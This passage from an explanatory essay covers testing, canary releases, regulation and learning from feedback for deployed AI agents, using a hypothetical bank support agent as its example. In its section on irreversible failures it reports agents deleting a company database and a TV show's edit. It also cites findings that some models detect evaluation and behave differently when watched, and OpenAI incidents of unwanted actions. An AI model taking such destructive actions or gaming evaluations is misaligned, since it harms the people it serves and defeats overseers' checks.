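Two more faults began in late August. In one, a configuration change on some servers mistakenly made the model occasionally choose very unlikely words, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

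The third fault was in the code that picks the model's next word. In December 2024, Anthropic found that this code sometimes dropped the most probable word, and it added a workaround. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, whose symptoms came and went depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault.

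Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary releases. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. This is plausible. If a suite of 500 tasks had run on the live system when 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, about four trials would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four had failed, the score would have fallen by less than one point, well within the normal variation between runs. A suite that ran on correctly configured servers could not have detected the routing fault.

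Users noticed the faults, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in complaints. The three faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the reports contradicted each other and didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine server change made that day. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

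Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the reports persisted and became more frequent. Reports that described specific changes, gave examples of odd behaviour or showed patterns across different uses helped it isolate the causes. It has since built tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A bank can't gather as many reports, but it can run a few test tasks through its live system every day.

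### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring, this time caused by product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, only one of which was an ordinary bug.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic changed it back. Anthropic knew about the loss of quality from its tests, but it misjudged whether users would accept that loss in exchange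 for speed, which it could learn only from users.

Anthropic introduced the bug on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can check why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn of that session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

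This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests of the parts and the whole, and internal use by employees. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, a case that is easy to overlook in testing. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers didn't see it even in the version that outside users had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

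Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. The reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but because the code was already known to be faulty, it doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model would raise on ordinary changes.

The last change, made on April 16, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and seen no drop in scores on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

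A 3% drop in one evaluation could be chance, particularly when a team runs many evaluations, and Anthropic gives no margin of error or number of trials. The drop is more convincing because it appeared with two models and because removing a single line leaves few other explanations. A wider suite showed the drop without involving more customers, which suggests that the earlier tests did not show it because their suite was too narrow.

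User reports were again hard to interpret. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before two of the three changes had been released. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, this decline did not show up in employees' own use or in the evaluations. Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users submitted feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

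In both years, users noticed a problem before Anthropic's tests were any help, and a precise description helped much more than another complaint. In the bank's case, an engineer could do almost nothing with "the agent is worse this week" but could try to reproduce "the agent forgot my account number after I came back from lunch."

### Shadow mode, employees and canaries

A team can reduce the harm from undiscovered faults by controlling who gets a new version first. It might run the agent in shadow mode, then let employees use it, then release it to a few customers and gradually add more.

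If an employee properly checks each of the agent's proposals in shadow mode, the bank sees a failure the first time it happens instead of after 20 customers have had the same problem, and the customer never receives the bad answer. Shadow mode doesn't make rare situations more common, so the 1-in-1,000 fault still takes about 15 weeks to find. Shadow mode also takes at least as much staff time as before, and an employee who has approved a hundred good proposals may stop reading them carefully.

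Software engineers have an automatic version, which Google's *Canarying Releases* calls traffic teeing. It sends a copy of each request to the new software and discards the response. This tests the new software on realistic requests, but Google warns that it works less well when requests change stored data, because the old and new software can interfere with each other. With an agent, only the first reply is a fair comparison. If the old system asks the customer for a card number and the new agent would have asked for an address, the customer's next message answers a question the new agent never asked. The bank would also have to stop the shadow agent from actually cancelling cards.

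Employees who use the agent internally can test whole conversations, including the awkward second and third messages. Their reports are likely to be more precise than customers', and the bank can easily compensate employees if something goes wrong. But employees know the rules and the product, so they may avoid requests that confuse customers. They also need to use the same version as customers. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code rather than the one for testing new features.

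In Google's example of a canary release, a new version that fails on 20% of requests goes to 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. That 1% could easily pass for normal variation, so engineers have to check each version's error rate separately to see the fault. They should also compare the two versions over the same period, since users behave differently on weekdays and weekends. If the new version looks healthy, the team sends it more traffic in stages. Google suggests watching for obvious problems such as crashes in the first small stage and leaving subtler measures for later stages with more traffic.

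How much a canary helps depends on when the failures occur. Let q be the chance that someone reports a failure, s the share of customers on the new version, v the number of cases a week, and T the number of weeks between the first report and the repair. The expected number of failures is then about

1/q + s·r·v·T

The first term counts the failures up to the first report, and the second counts those that happen while the team works on a fix. The canary makes s smaller, which reduces only the second term.

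Suppose the bank's new version fails in 5% of cases, customers report one failure in 20, and repairs take two weeks. If the bank releases the version to everyone, it causes ten failures a week. The first report comes after about two weeks and 20 failures, and another 20 occur during the repair, making 40 in total. With a 10% canary, the version causes one failure a week, so the first report takes about 20 weeks. Two more failures occur during the repair, making 22 in total. The canary prevents 18 of the 20 failures during the repair but none of the 20 before the first report, and the bank takes 18 weeks longer to discover the problem.

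The bank is unlikely to run a canary for 20 weeks. If its rule is to widen the release after two weeks unless someone complains, the faulty version will usually pass, because there will have been about 40 cases and two failures, with only a 10% chance that anyone reported one.

For a company with a million cases a week, the same fault causes 50,000 failures a week. The first report arrives within minutes, but if the repair took two weeks, 100,000 cases would fail. A 1% canary would reduce that to 1,000, which is why canaries are so useful to large services. Google's example assumes that engineers take about as long to detect and reverse a bad release with a canary as without one. That is reasonable for a busy website that counts errors automatically, but not for a bank that gets 200 cases a week and relies on complaints to find faults.

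The bank can fix this by having employees check every canary case. With a 10% canary, that means 20 cases a week. If they catch every failure, they will find the 5% fault in about a week, after the agent has served about one customer badly. A small canary with full checking therefore seems much better for the bank than a larger one that relies on customers to report problems.

### Failures that cannot be undone

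Waiting for failures makes sense if the bank can put them right afterwards. If an agent orders the wrong card design, the bank can apologise and send another card. But if the agent sends a customer's savings to a thief or shows one customer's address to another, fixing the agent protects later customers without undoing the harm already done.

A fault in one case out of 1,000 would affect about ten of the bank's customers a year. If each failure costs $50, the bank loses about $500 a year and can reasonably wait for complaints. If each costs $50,000, it loses about $500,000. Customers who lose that much will almost certainly report it, so the bank would not have to wait for 20 failures. But some of the worst failures are hard to notice. A customer may never learn that the agent disclosed her address to someone else. Google notes that its canary calculation covers availability but not incidents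 such as data leaks.

Some failures also happen too quickly for monitoring to help. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor's programming tool deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Nobody could read an alert, understand it and stop the agent in that time. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent, with access to a production server, that reportedly deleted a television show's finished edit weeks before its release. Even a canary release to one customer would be too large if it put that customer's only copy of the data at risk. Press reports like these can't show how often such failures happen.

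On this argument, a team should never use live feedback to find out whether an agent will do something severe and irreversible. It should test for that beforehand, in an environment where the agent can delete only a copy of a database. Ruling out a given failure rate takes as many trials without a failure in testing as in real use, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 still takes 3,000. But the bank can run 3,000 simulated fraud attempts without waiting 15 weeks.

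People can only write tests for failures they have imagined. Anthropic's automated tests missed what happened when someone resumed a session after an hour. The bank's agent could pass thousands of tests about fraud and still delete records while trying to tidy them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in real use. If they do, even a test for the right failure could give a false result.

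The reply is correct about tests, but it is a weak reason to rely on live feedback for severe failures, because live feedback reveals an unimagined failure only after someone has suffered it. A team can also prevent some harms without imagining how they would happen. For example, the τ-bench grader catches any unwanted change to the shop's database, including changes its designers never thought of. If the bank doesn't give the agent a tool for deleting records or sending large sums, it doesn't have to predict why the agent might use one. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on such limits.

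The bank should therefore decide what the agent may do based on which actions the bank can reverse. The agent could replace cards after passing the tests and a checked canary release. Employees could keep handling large transfers until the agent has a long record in shadow mode, and perhaps permanently. Live feedback would remain the main way to find unexpected failures in the actions the bank can undo, which are probably most of the agent's actions.

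### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act will require monitoring after release for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in finance. A support agent that replaces cards would probably not be covered, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness probably would be.

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The provider must write a monitoring plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. The article doesn't specify how many cases to review or what method to use. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

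Under *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition as it stood in May 2026, organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. A bank that bought a high-risk agent from another company couldn't leave all the monitoring to the seller.

Most of this is not yet in force. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed the rules this year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

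The United States has published advice rather than a comparable requirement. The report by Rao and colleagues, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops whose participants included about 200 outside experts. Rao and colleagues conclude that tests before release are valuable but can't account for the conditions of real use, so developers also need to measure systems after release. They found few established methods for doing so, and practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. Unsettled questions include how often to monitor a system and how much of the checking to automate.

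The EU also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under *Article 73*, in the Commission's edition, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement. It then has to investigate and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. A team used to correcting its agent within hours would have to save the old version and contact the authorities first. The deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If customers don't report a failure and nobody reviews the case, the deadline never starts, which makes the separate duty to look actively for problems more important.

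## Can a team enter a new domain on feedback alone?

Feedback from real use is biased, and at 200 cases a week it is also slow. A team could accept this and still decide not to write tests for a domain it barely knows. The argument for that decision has four premises: nobody can list a new domain's cases in advance; real cases are the right sample, since they are the work the agent has to do; feedback on those cases arrives anyway; and each correction improves the agent, so an agent that starts badly will get better as it works. If all four hold, the bank can limit what its agent is allowed to do, launch it, and rely on feedback from employees and customers to improve it.

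### The case for skipping the tests

*AI Evals* supports the first premise. Husain and Shankar's guide, drawn from a course they have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends reading real transcripts before writing detailed criteria. Reviewers change their minds about what counts as good as they read, which the guide calls criteria drift. In one example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires, so a test written from the policy would pass every conversation. Only after reading a few of them does the reviewer realise that customers find the process frustrating.

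In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) measured how much early criteria can miss. Thirty people worked with an agent on scientific abstracts or charts, asking for changes until they were satisfied. The agent's first drafts scored 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts on criteria that a language model had written from the instructions alone. The same drafts scored 82.3% and 66.4% on the criteria built up by the end of the sessions.

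This doesn't rule out listing the criteria in advance. The researchers also had people write general criteria themselves. For the abstracts, written by doctoral students used to publishing papers, these caught about as many faults as the criteria from the sessions. For the charts, where participants came from many professions, the session criteria caught about 18% more. People who know the work well can apparently write down more of what they know than the first premise allows, and the bank employs such people.

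Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* defends the second premise most forcefully. Raindrop sells software that monitors agents in use, and the post replies to the chief executive of Braintrust, which sells testing tools, so neither side is neutral, and Raindrop's author admits to the incentive. Raindrop argues that a test suite becomes a collection of problems the team already knows about, while users keep asking for things nobody imagined. When companies shipped software on CD-ROMs, a bug could take years to fix, so heavy testing made sense. On the web a fix takes minutes, so most teams test the critical parts and monitor everything else. Raindrop also quotes an engineer at Replit, a programming platform, who writes that a test set "will constantly lag behind" what users do.

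The comparison with web software works only if the team can find a fault quickly and undo the damage. Raindrop says that an A/B test gives answers within hours, and suggests trying a new model on 1% of users. That may be right for customers who record millions of events, but the bank has far too little traffic. Raindrop still recommends a smoke test of about 100 cases before each release, to check quickly for known or disastrous faults. It also relies on tests for its own product, which has to recognise faults in other companies' agents, and says that without them "it would be impossible to make changes without breaking production".

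The feedback that arrives anyway is mainly ratings and other verdicts. Corrections have to come from the bank's employees, who have other work to do.

### How Claude Code began

Claude Code entered its domain on feedback. The engineer who built the first prototype gave it to his team about two days later. Anthropic added tests later, first for narrow matters such as brevity and file edits, and then for over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the user needs. Anthropic believes that teams can get surprisingly far on manual checks, internal use and intuition, but that this stops working once an agent has many users. The team behind Bolt, which builds apps from written requests, also waited until its agent was widely used, then spent three months building a test system.

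The Claude Code team still works partly this way, as two of its members explain in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only those that enough employees keep using. It also ranks users' complaints and writes tests for the most important ones first. Users disliked it, for example, when the agent told them to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Before launch, a team would be unlikely to write a test for whether the agent tells users to go to sleep, so the first premise seems right here.

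Once the team finds such problems, though, it writes tests for them. It also runs all its tests on each new model before switching to it. Cat Wu, one of the two, says that the tests don't cover everything and that the team isn't completely confident that a change to the instructions is an improvement.

Claude Code had advantages that the bank lacks. Its builders used it themselves and could judge its work expertly, and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. The bank's employees can judge whether an agent followed the policy, but they don't have the customers' problems, and they can't undo a mistake that leaves a customer without a card for a week. Claude Code is also a success. If a product launched on feedback alone and drove away its first users, probably no one would publish an account of how it was tested.

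### Telling a regression from noise

Anthropic's main objection to continuing without tests is that a team can't tell a real regression from noise. The team can only wait for users to complain that the agent feels worse, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope the fix hasn't broken something else.

The bank would have this problem from the start. Suppose its agent fails in 10% of cases and customers report one failure in 20, so the bank gets about one complaint a week. A new instruction then doubles the failure rate, and complaints rise to about two a week. If complaints arrive independently, the old version would also have produced two or more in about a quarter of weeks, so a single week with two complaints is weak evidence that the agent has got worse. With 50 test tasks, the bank could run both versions ten times on each task and probably detect a change of that size the same day,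 provided the tasks included whatever the instruction had broken.

This objection weakens as traffic grows. If complaints double at a company with a million cases a week, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the company still has to work out which of its many changes caused the increase, and that took Anthropic weeks in both 2025 and 2026, even with a test suite.

### Does one company's feedback help another?

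In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat live feedback as a substitute for tests that nobody has written. In their account, as models saturate a public test suite, only its hardest items still distinguish good models from each other, and few experts can write such items. A company that pays for them captures only part of the benefit, because everyone else can use the suite too, so companies pay for too few. To compensate, companies have experts review the agent's work in deployment, which Esposito and Zhang call "expensive, fragile, and non-transferable". What one company learns doesn't easily help the next, and each pays to solve much the same problem.

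The paper has no data on such feedback loops. Its data are on experts' pay and come from micro1, which supplies experts for training and evaluating AI and benefits if clients believe that good evaluators are scarce. The argument is still plausible, but it is mainly about waste across the economy. A single bank doesn't need its feedback to help a competitor. The problem would matter more to a company that sells one agent to 50 banks, or to a bank that starts using its agent for mortgages.

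Some feedback may also be less local than Esposito and Zhang suggest. Wang and colleagues compared the criteria that emerged from different people's sessions and found that about 70% of each person's criteria also appeared in most other people's. But those people were all doing the same 20 tasks, which would never be true of two banks.

### Learning from a perfect teacher

The fourth premise, that corrections make the agent better, is the easiest to test by experiment. Tablan and colleagues claim that the feedback that companies already get is enough for an agent to keep learning. The most direct evidence is their experiment in which an agent wrote rules for itself over four rounds of the same 97 banking tasks.

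The agent's memory starts empty, and the agent can save a rule only after a conversation has ended, which keeps confident mistakes out. The experiment had three conditions, which differ in what the agent has to learn from:

- In the control condition, it can search the policy documents but has no memory.
- With outcome verdicts, it records what worked after a success. After a failure it may record only what to avoid, because it doesn't know what would have been right.
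- With corrections, it also learns after each failure where its actions differed from the correct ones.

| Model | Feedback | Success rate over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

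For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline and corrections to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks the agent had never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five with verdicts. A second run without memory would also have solved a few of the 84 by luck, so the five are weak evidence of improvement, but luck can't explain most of the 22. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, gained even more percentage points from corrections. By its fourth round it was solving 48 tasks, up from 26 in the first.

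The first round, when every task was new, is more revealing than the total. Late in that round, the agent's memory held rules from most of the earlier tasks, so if those rules had helped with new tasks, the agent should already have been ahead of the baseline. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in that round with corrections and 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. Both differences could be due to chance. Nearly all of the measured improvement came from repeating the same tasks. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on a different decisive rule, so a lesson from one rarely applies to another.

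They say the memory is more than a list of answers. The rules describe situations instead of particular customers, and a different model can use them. When Mistral Large read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, higher than it had reached with its own rules. This is useful to a bank that expects to change models. But Mistral Large was doing the same 97 tasks that the rules came from, so this result doesn't show that the rules help with new tasks either.

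How much this matters depends on how often the bank's cases repeat. Much support work is repetitive, so an agent that learns to handle a common request after one correction would be very useful. In a new domain, though, every kind of case is unfamiliar at first, and the rare ones remain unfamiliar for years.

The feedback was also far better than the bank could expect. Mistral Large received 248 flawless corrections over the first three rounds, and at a bank an expert would have had to supply each one. Here they came from the test suite, so somebody had to write 97 tasks and their solutions before the agent could learn anything. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a team can do without tests. Tablan and colleagues, who sell the memory system, treat noisy feedback as out of scope and ran each condition only once.

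### Tasks the agent has not seen before

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) give their agent each task only once. The agent delivers one result and receives one response, made up of a score and a written comment. It works through either 2,000 office tasks, such as turning spreadsheets into a formatted workbook, or 1,800 AI research tasks. The researchers then test it on 200 unseen tasks of the same kind.

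They compared four ways of learning. EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills, and CASCADE retrieves past successes as examples. REINFORCE++ retrains the model on its own attempts to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers' own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, restores a saved copy of the workspace after each task and has the agent retry it seven times. A copy of the original model writes a marking scheme based on the task, the first attempt and the user's response. It uses the scheme to score the new attempts, and training then favours the better ones.

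The table shows the results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that a user could run privately. The change columns give the average difference over the whole stream of tasks, compared with an agent that never learned.

| Method | Office work: change during use | Office work: score on unseen tasks | Research: change during use | Research: score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 40.2 | 0 | 21.3 |
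| EvoSkill | −6.5 | 40.9 | −1.1 | 26.9 |
| CASCADE | +0.9 | 45.6 | +2.5 | 24.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | −0.4 | 44.5 | +5.6 | 37.0 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +4.5 | 46.8 | +10.7 | 41.2 |

All four methods improved the score on unseen tasks, so lessons from feedback can carry over to new cases, at least when the cases are closely related. The researchers built the tasks to share files and skills. But on office work, an agent using EvoSkill did worse than one that never learned. EvoSkill's stored guidance sometimes didn't fit the task.

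An average can also hide a decline on some kinds of task. After retraining with REINFORCE++, the agent's score on unseen development tasks rose from 37.0 to 61.3, while its score on operations tasks fell from 48.5 to 42.3. If the 200 tasks divide evenly among the five roles, each role has only 40, so the fall could be chance. But without those 200 tasks, a team would have had no scores to check for a decline.

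The bank would have trouble copying the most successful method. It can restore a database, but it can't ask the customer to repeat the conversation seven times, so it would need a simulated customer. It would also need a lot of feedback. In the research tasks, Self-Rewarded Exploration came close to REINFORCE++'s final level after 500 responses. If 2% of the bank's customers leave ratings, collecting 500 would take more than two years. The users in this experiment were language models that marked the work against hidden criteria, so the feedback again came from a test suite.

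Wang and colleagues studied 30 real people, 20 of whom each did 20 tasks with an agent that learned between sessions. Some agents kept written notes on the person's preferences and procedures, while others had their model retrained to prefer the final version of the work over the first draft. The researchers scored the agent's first draft for each new task, before the person had commented on it.

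Compared with an agent that hadn't learned, the agents with notes and the retrained agents both gained 3.7 percentage points on abstracts. On charts, the agents with notes gained 9.9 points and the retrained ones 12.1. The agents then did 30 further tasks with no help. On these, the agents with notes gained 3.3 points on abstracts and 2.2 on charts, while the retrained ones gained 5.0 on both. The gains on charts may have shrunk partly because the agent that hadn't learned already scored between 86% and 90% on the further chart tasks, which left less room for improvement.

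These results are encouraging for so few sessions, but the score on the further tasks is not an independent measure of quality. A language model wrote the criteria partly from what each person had asked for in the 20 sessions, and the agent had learned from those same requests. The experiment shows that an agent can learn one person's standards and apply them to similar work, but it is weaker evidence on whether anyone else would prefer the result. On criteria that most participants shared, the gain during the sessions was between 6% and 9% for charts and under 2% for abstracts.

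The kind of feedback also mattered. In a separate comparison, learning from everything people did, including their edits to the files and the plan, added 4.1 points for abstracts and 9.2 for charts, while learning from their messages alone added 1.1 and 1.6. The bank's customers can only send messages, but its employees could edit the agent's proposals in shadow mode, and the agent would probably learn much more from those edits.

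### Bad feedback and forgetting

In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of the feedback is wrong. Pioneer Agent is software from their company, Fastino Labs, that retrains small language models using records of the models' failures. For each of seven combinations of model and public test, they created three batches of artificial usage records. Harmful examples, such as questions with false premises or attempts to manipulate the model, made up 15%, 25% and 40% of the batches, respectively.

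The comparison baseline naively retrained each model on everything. About 30% of the noisy failures had no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the harmful examples had a wrong correction. Pioneer Agent instead discards the examples it judges harmful and goes back to the previous version whenever a new one scores worse.

On school mathematics problems, the naively retrained Qwen3-8B model fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch and ended at 64.7%. With Pioneer Agent, the same model rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. Almost all the damage from naive retraining came with the first batch, when only 15% of the examples were harmful.

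The paper's abstract exaggerates this damage by claiming that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points". That number is the final gap between the two methods on a set of trivia questions. The gap was already 39.5 points before any bad feedback arrived, and the naive method's score on those questions fell by less than one point. Across the seven scenarios, the naive method's largest fall from start to finish was 6.9 points, and in one scenario its score improved.

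Another of their experiments is more informative for a team that plans to pay for expert corrections, because every example came with the right answer, including the harmful ones. Naive retraining with 40% harmful examples reached 64.4%, compared with 56.6% for the untrained model, 71.2% for training on clean examples alone and 72.2% for Pioneer Agent. The last two scores are too close to tell apart on 572 questions. Correct answers helped, but they helped less when the examples included cases the model shouldn't have learned from, so the bank would have to choose its cases as well as correct them.

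Training a model on feedback, even good feedback, can make it lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Pioneer Agent updates a model that it has trained before, it mixes in 10% to 20% of the old training examples. It also keeps a set of cases that the model used to get right, and rejects a new version that gets more than two of them wrong. In a trial on sorting customer requests, a second update lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system restored the earlier version.

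Agents that write rules instead of retraining have similar problems. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, when Mistral Large solved a task after learning from corrections, it solved it again in the next round only 65% of the time. With verdicts alone the figure was 88%, perhaps because the agent was mostly repeating solutions it had worked out itself. Claude Sonnet 5 did better after corrections, at 83%, compared with 70% without memory. Tablan and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can wrongly apply a rule to a situation that only looks similar. An agent that has learned to cancel the card when a customer loses a wallet might cancel a card it should only have frozen.

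An agent's memories also deteriorate. Tablan and colleagues cite research by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an agent's memory to save space lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some limits on its behaviour. If the bank changes a policy, a rule that was correct when the agent wrote it can also stay in memory and conflict with the new document.

Pioneer Agent uses a regression suite to protect against all this. Software selects the suite's tasks from real or simulated use, but they are fixed cases with known answers, and every new version has to pass them. Of the four learning systems, Pioneer Agent relies most openly on tests, and its developers worried most about bad feedback.

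### Why improvement is not a measure of quality

Feedback can be enough to improve an agent if cases recur or closely resemble each other, the feedback is usually right, and something stops bad updates from reaching customers. The bank could probably meet those conditions for replacement cards. Requests are frequent, an employee can see the correct action immediately, and a mistaken order is easy to correct. Disputed transactions are much less suitable because they vary more and the bank may not learn the right answer for weeks. The bank could reasonably start with replacement cards much as Anthropic did with Claude Code, using employees' corrections and very few tests.

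A team with only feedback still wouldn't know how good the agent was. Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, but the model still failed in 83% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at about half the tasks even in its best round. A team that saw only the steady improvement might well have thought either agent was ready for customers.

The bank could also measure quality from live cases by having an employee grade a random sample before the agent learns from them. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they scored first drafts. At a success rate of 80%, a sample of 20 cases a week has a margin of error of 17.5 points after one week and 5.5 points after ten. But an agent that learns from every case will have changed many times in those ten weeks, so the average will cover many versions, most of them no longer in use. If an update in the ninth week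 did serious damage, the average would barely change.

The bank could measure the agent by stopping it from learning for ten weeks, but then the bank would give up the improvement it wanted from feedback. Otherwise, the bank has to give each version of the agent the same tasks and compare the results, which means keeping a test suite, even if every task came from a real customer.

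## Can records of real use be turned into tests?

Records of an agent's real use can supply test cases. A team can turn individual failures into tests, build a suite from ordinary sessions, or replay thousands of old conversations with a new model.

### From a failure to a regression test

Suppose a customer who has lost her wallet reports that the bank's agent froze her card when the policy required cancelling it. To turn this into a test, an engineer first restores her account as it stood before the conversation, the policy then in force, and the messages she sent. The engineer then sets the test to pass only if the database shows the card as cancelled and nothing else has changed, and runs it on the version that made the mistake. If that version passes, the test hasn't captured the failure, perhaps because the restored account lacks whatever misled the agent. Once the old version fails,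 the team repairs the agent and checks that the new version passes.

Each version has to be run more than once. If the agent makes this mistake one time in five, the old version will pass a single run 80% of the time, and so will a new version that fixes nothing. Fourteen passes in a row are better evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired agent would produce them only 4% of the time. Chance can also mislead the team when it reruns many failures at once. If the bank saved 40 failures of this kind and reran them on an agent whose error rate hadn't changed, the agent would pass about 32, and the team might wrongly credit its latest update.

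*Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, turns records of real use into tests for agents that its customers design. Zapier records every tool call, result and error in the same format that the running agent uses, so an engineer can turn a failed run into a test with very little extra work, ideally one click. The test can also use the recorded results instead of calling the real tools, so it doesn't send a customer's email a second time.

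Zapier also had to find the failures. Few customers clicked the rating buttons, so the company began asking "Did this run do what you expected?" as soon as an agent finished, and got noticeably more answers. A language model groups signs of frustration into a weekly report. Wilinski and Balocco also suggest reading the last conversations of customers who left in the past week, which is one of the few ways to learn from people who never complain.

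Most of Zapier's early tests checked a single step, such as whether the agent called the right tool next. Newer models that the team considered stronger then did worse on these tests. The tests came from records of the old model, so they required the steps it had taken and failed a new model that reached the goal in a different, equally good way. Zapier began letting the agent run to the end and grading the whole attempt. For each case, a person writes instructions for the LLM judge, such as to check whether the agent tried again after a calendar error.

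Recorded tool results are not enough for these longer tests, since a new model may make calls that the old one never made. Zapier therefore builds synthetic copies of customers' environments, and a test can take up to an hour. The bank should check that the agent cancelled the card and ignore the order of its lookups, except where order matters, such as verifying the caller's identity first. Wilinski and Balocco give no measurements, so their account is better evidence of how such tests go wrong than of how many failures the tests prevent.

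OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tests built from more serious incidents. During limited internal use, a model designed for long tasks took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new adversarial tests based on the incidents. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. OpenAI also warns that a model may not repeat a bad action in a replay, because of chance and because nobody can reconstruct the situation perfectly.

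It concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This also applies to a suite made from incidents, which contains only failures that somebody noticed. The bank's collection would have plenty of cases in which customers complained, but very few in which they thanked the agent for a refund and didn't notice that it never arrived. Passing every test would show that the known faults were gone, but the bank couldn't use that result to estimate how often the agent fails.

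### Tests from ordinary sessions

A team can avoid selecting for complaints by taking tests from ordinary work, whether or not it went wrong. Cursor does this for CursorBench, the suite it uses to compare models for its programming tool, by taking tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that software called Cursor Blame traces committed code (code an engineer has accepted into the project) back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. AlphaEval's tasks also came from real work, but experts had to help write each one.

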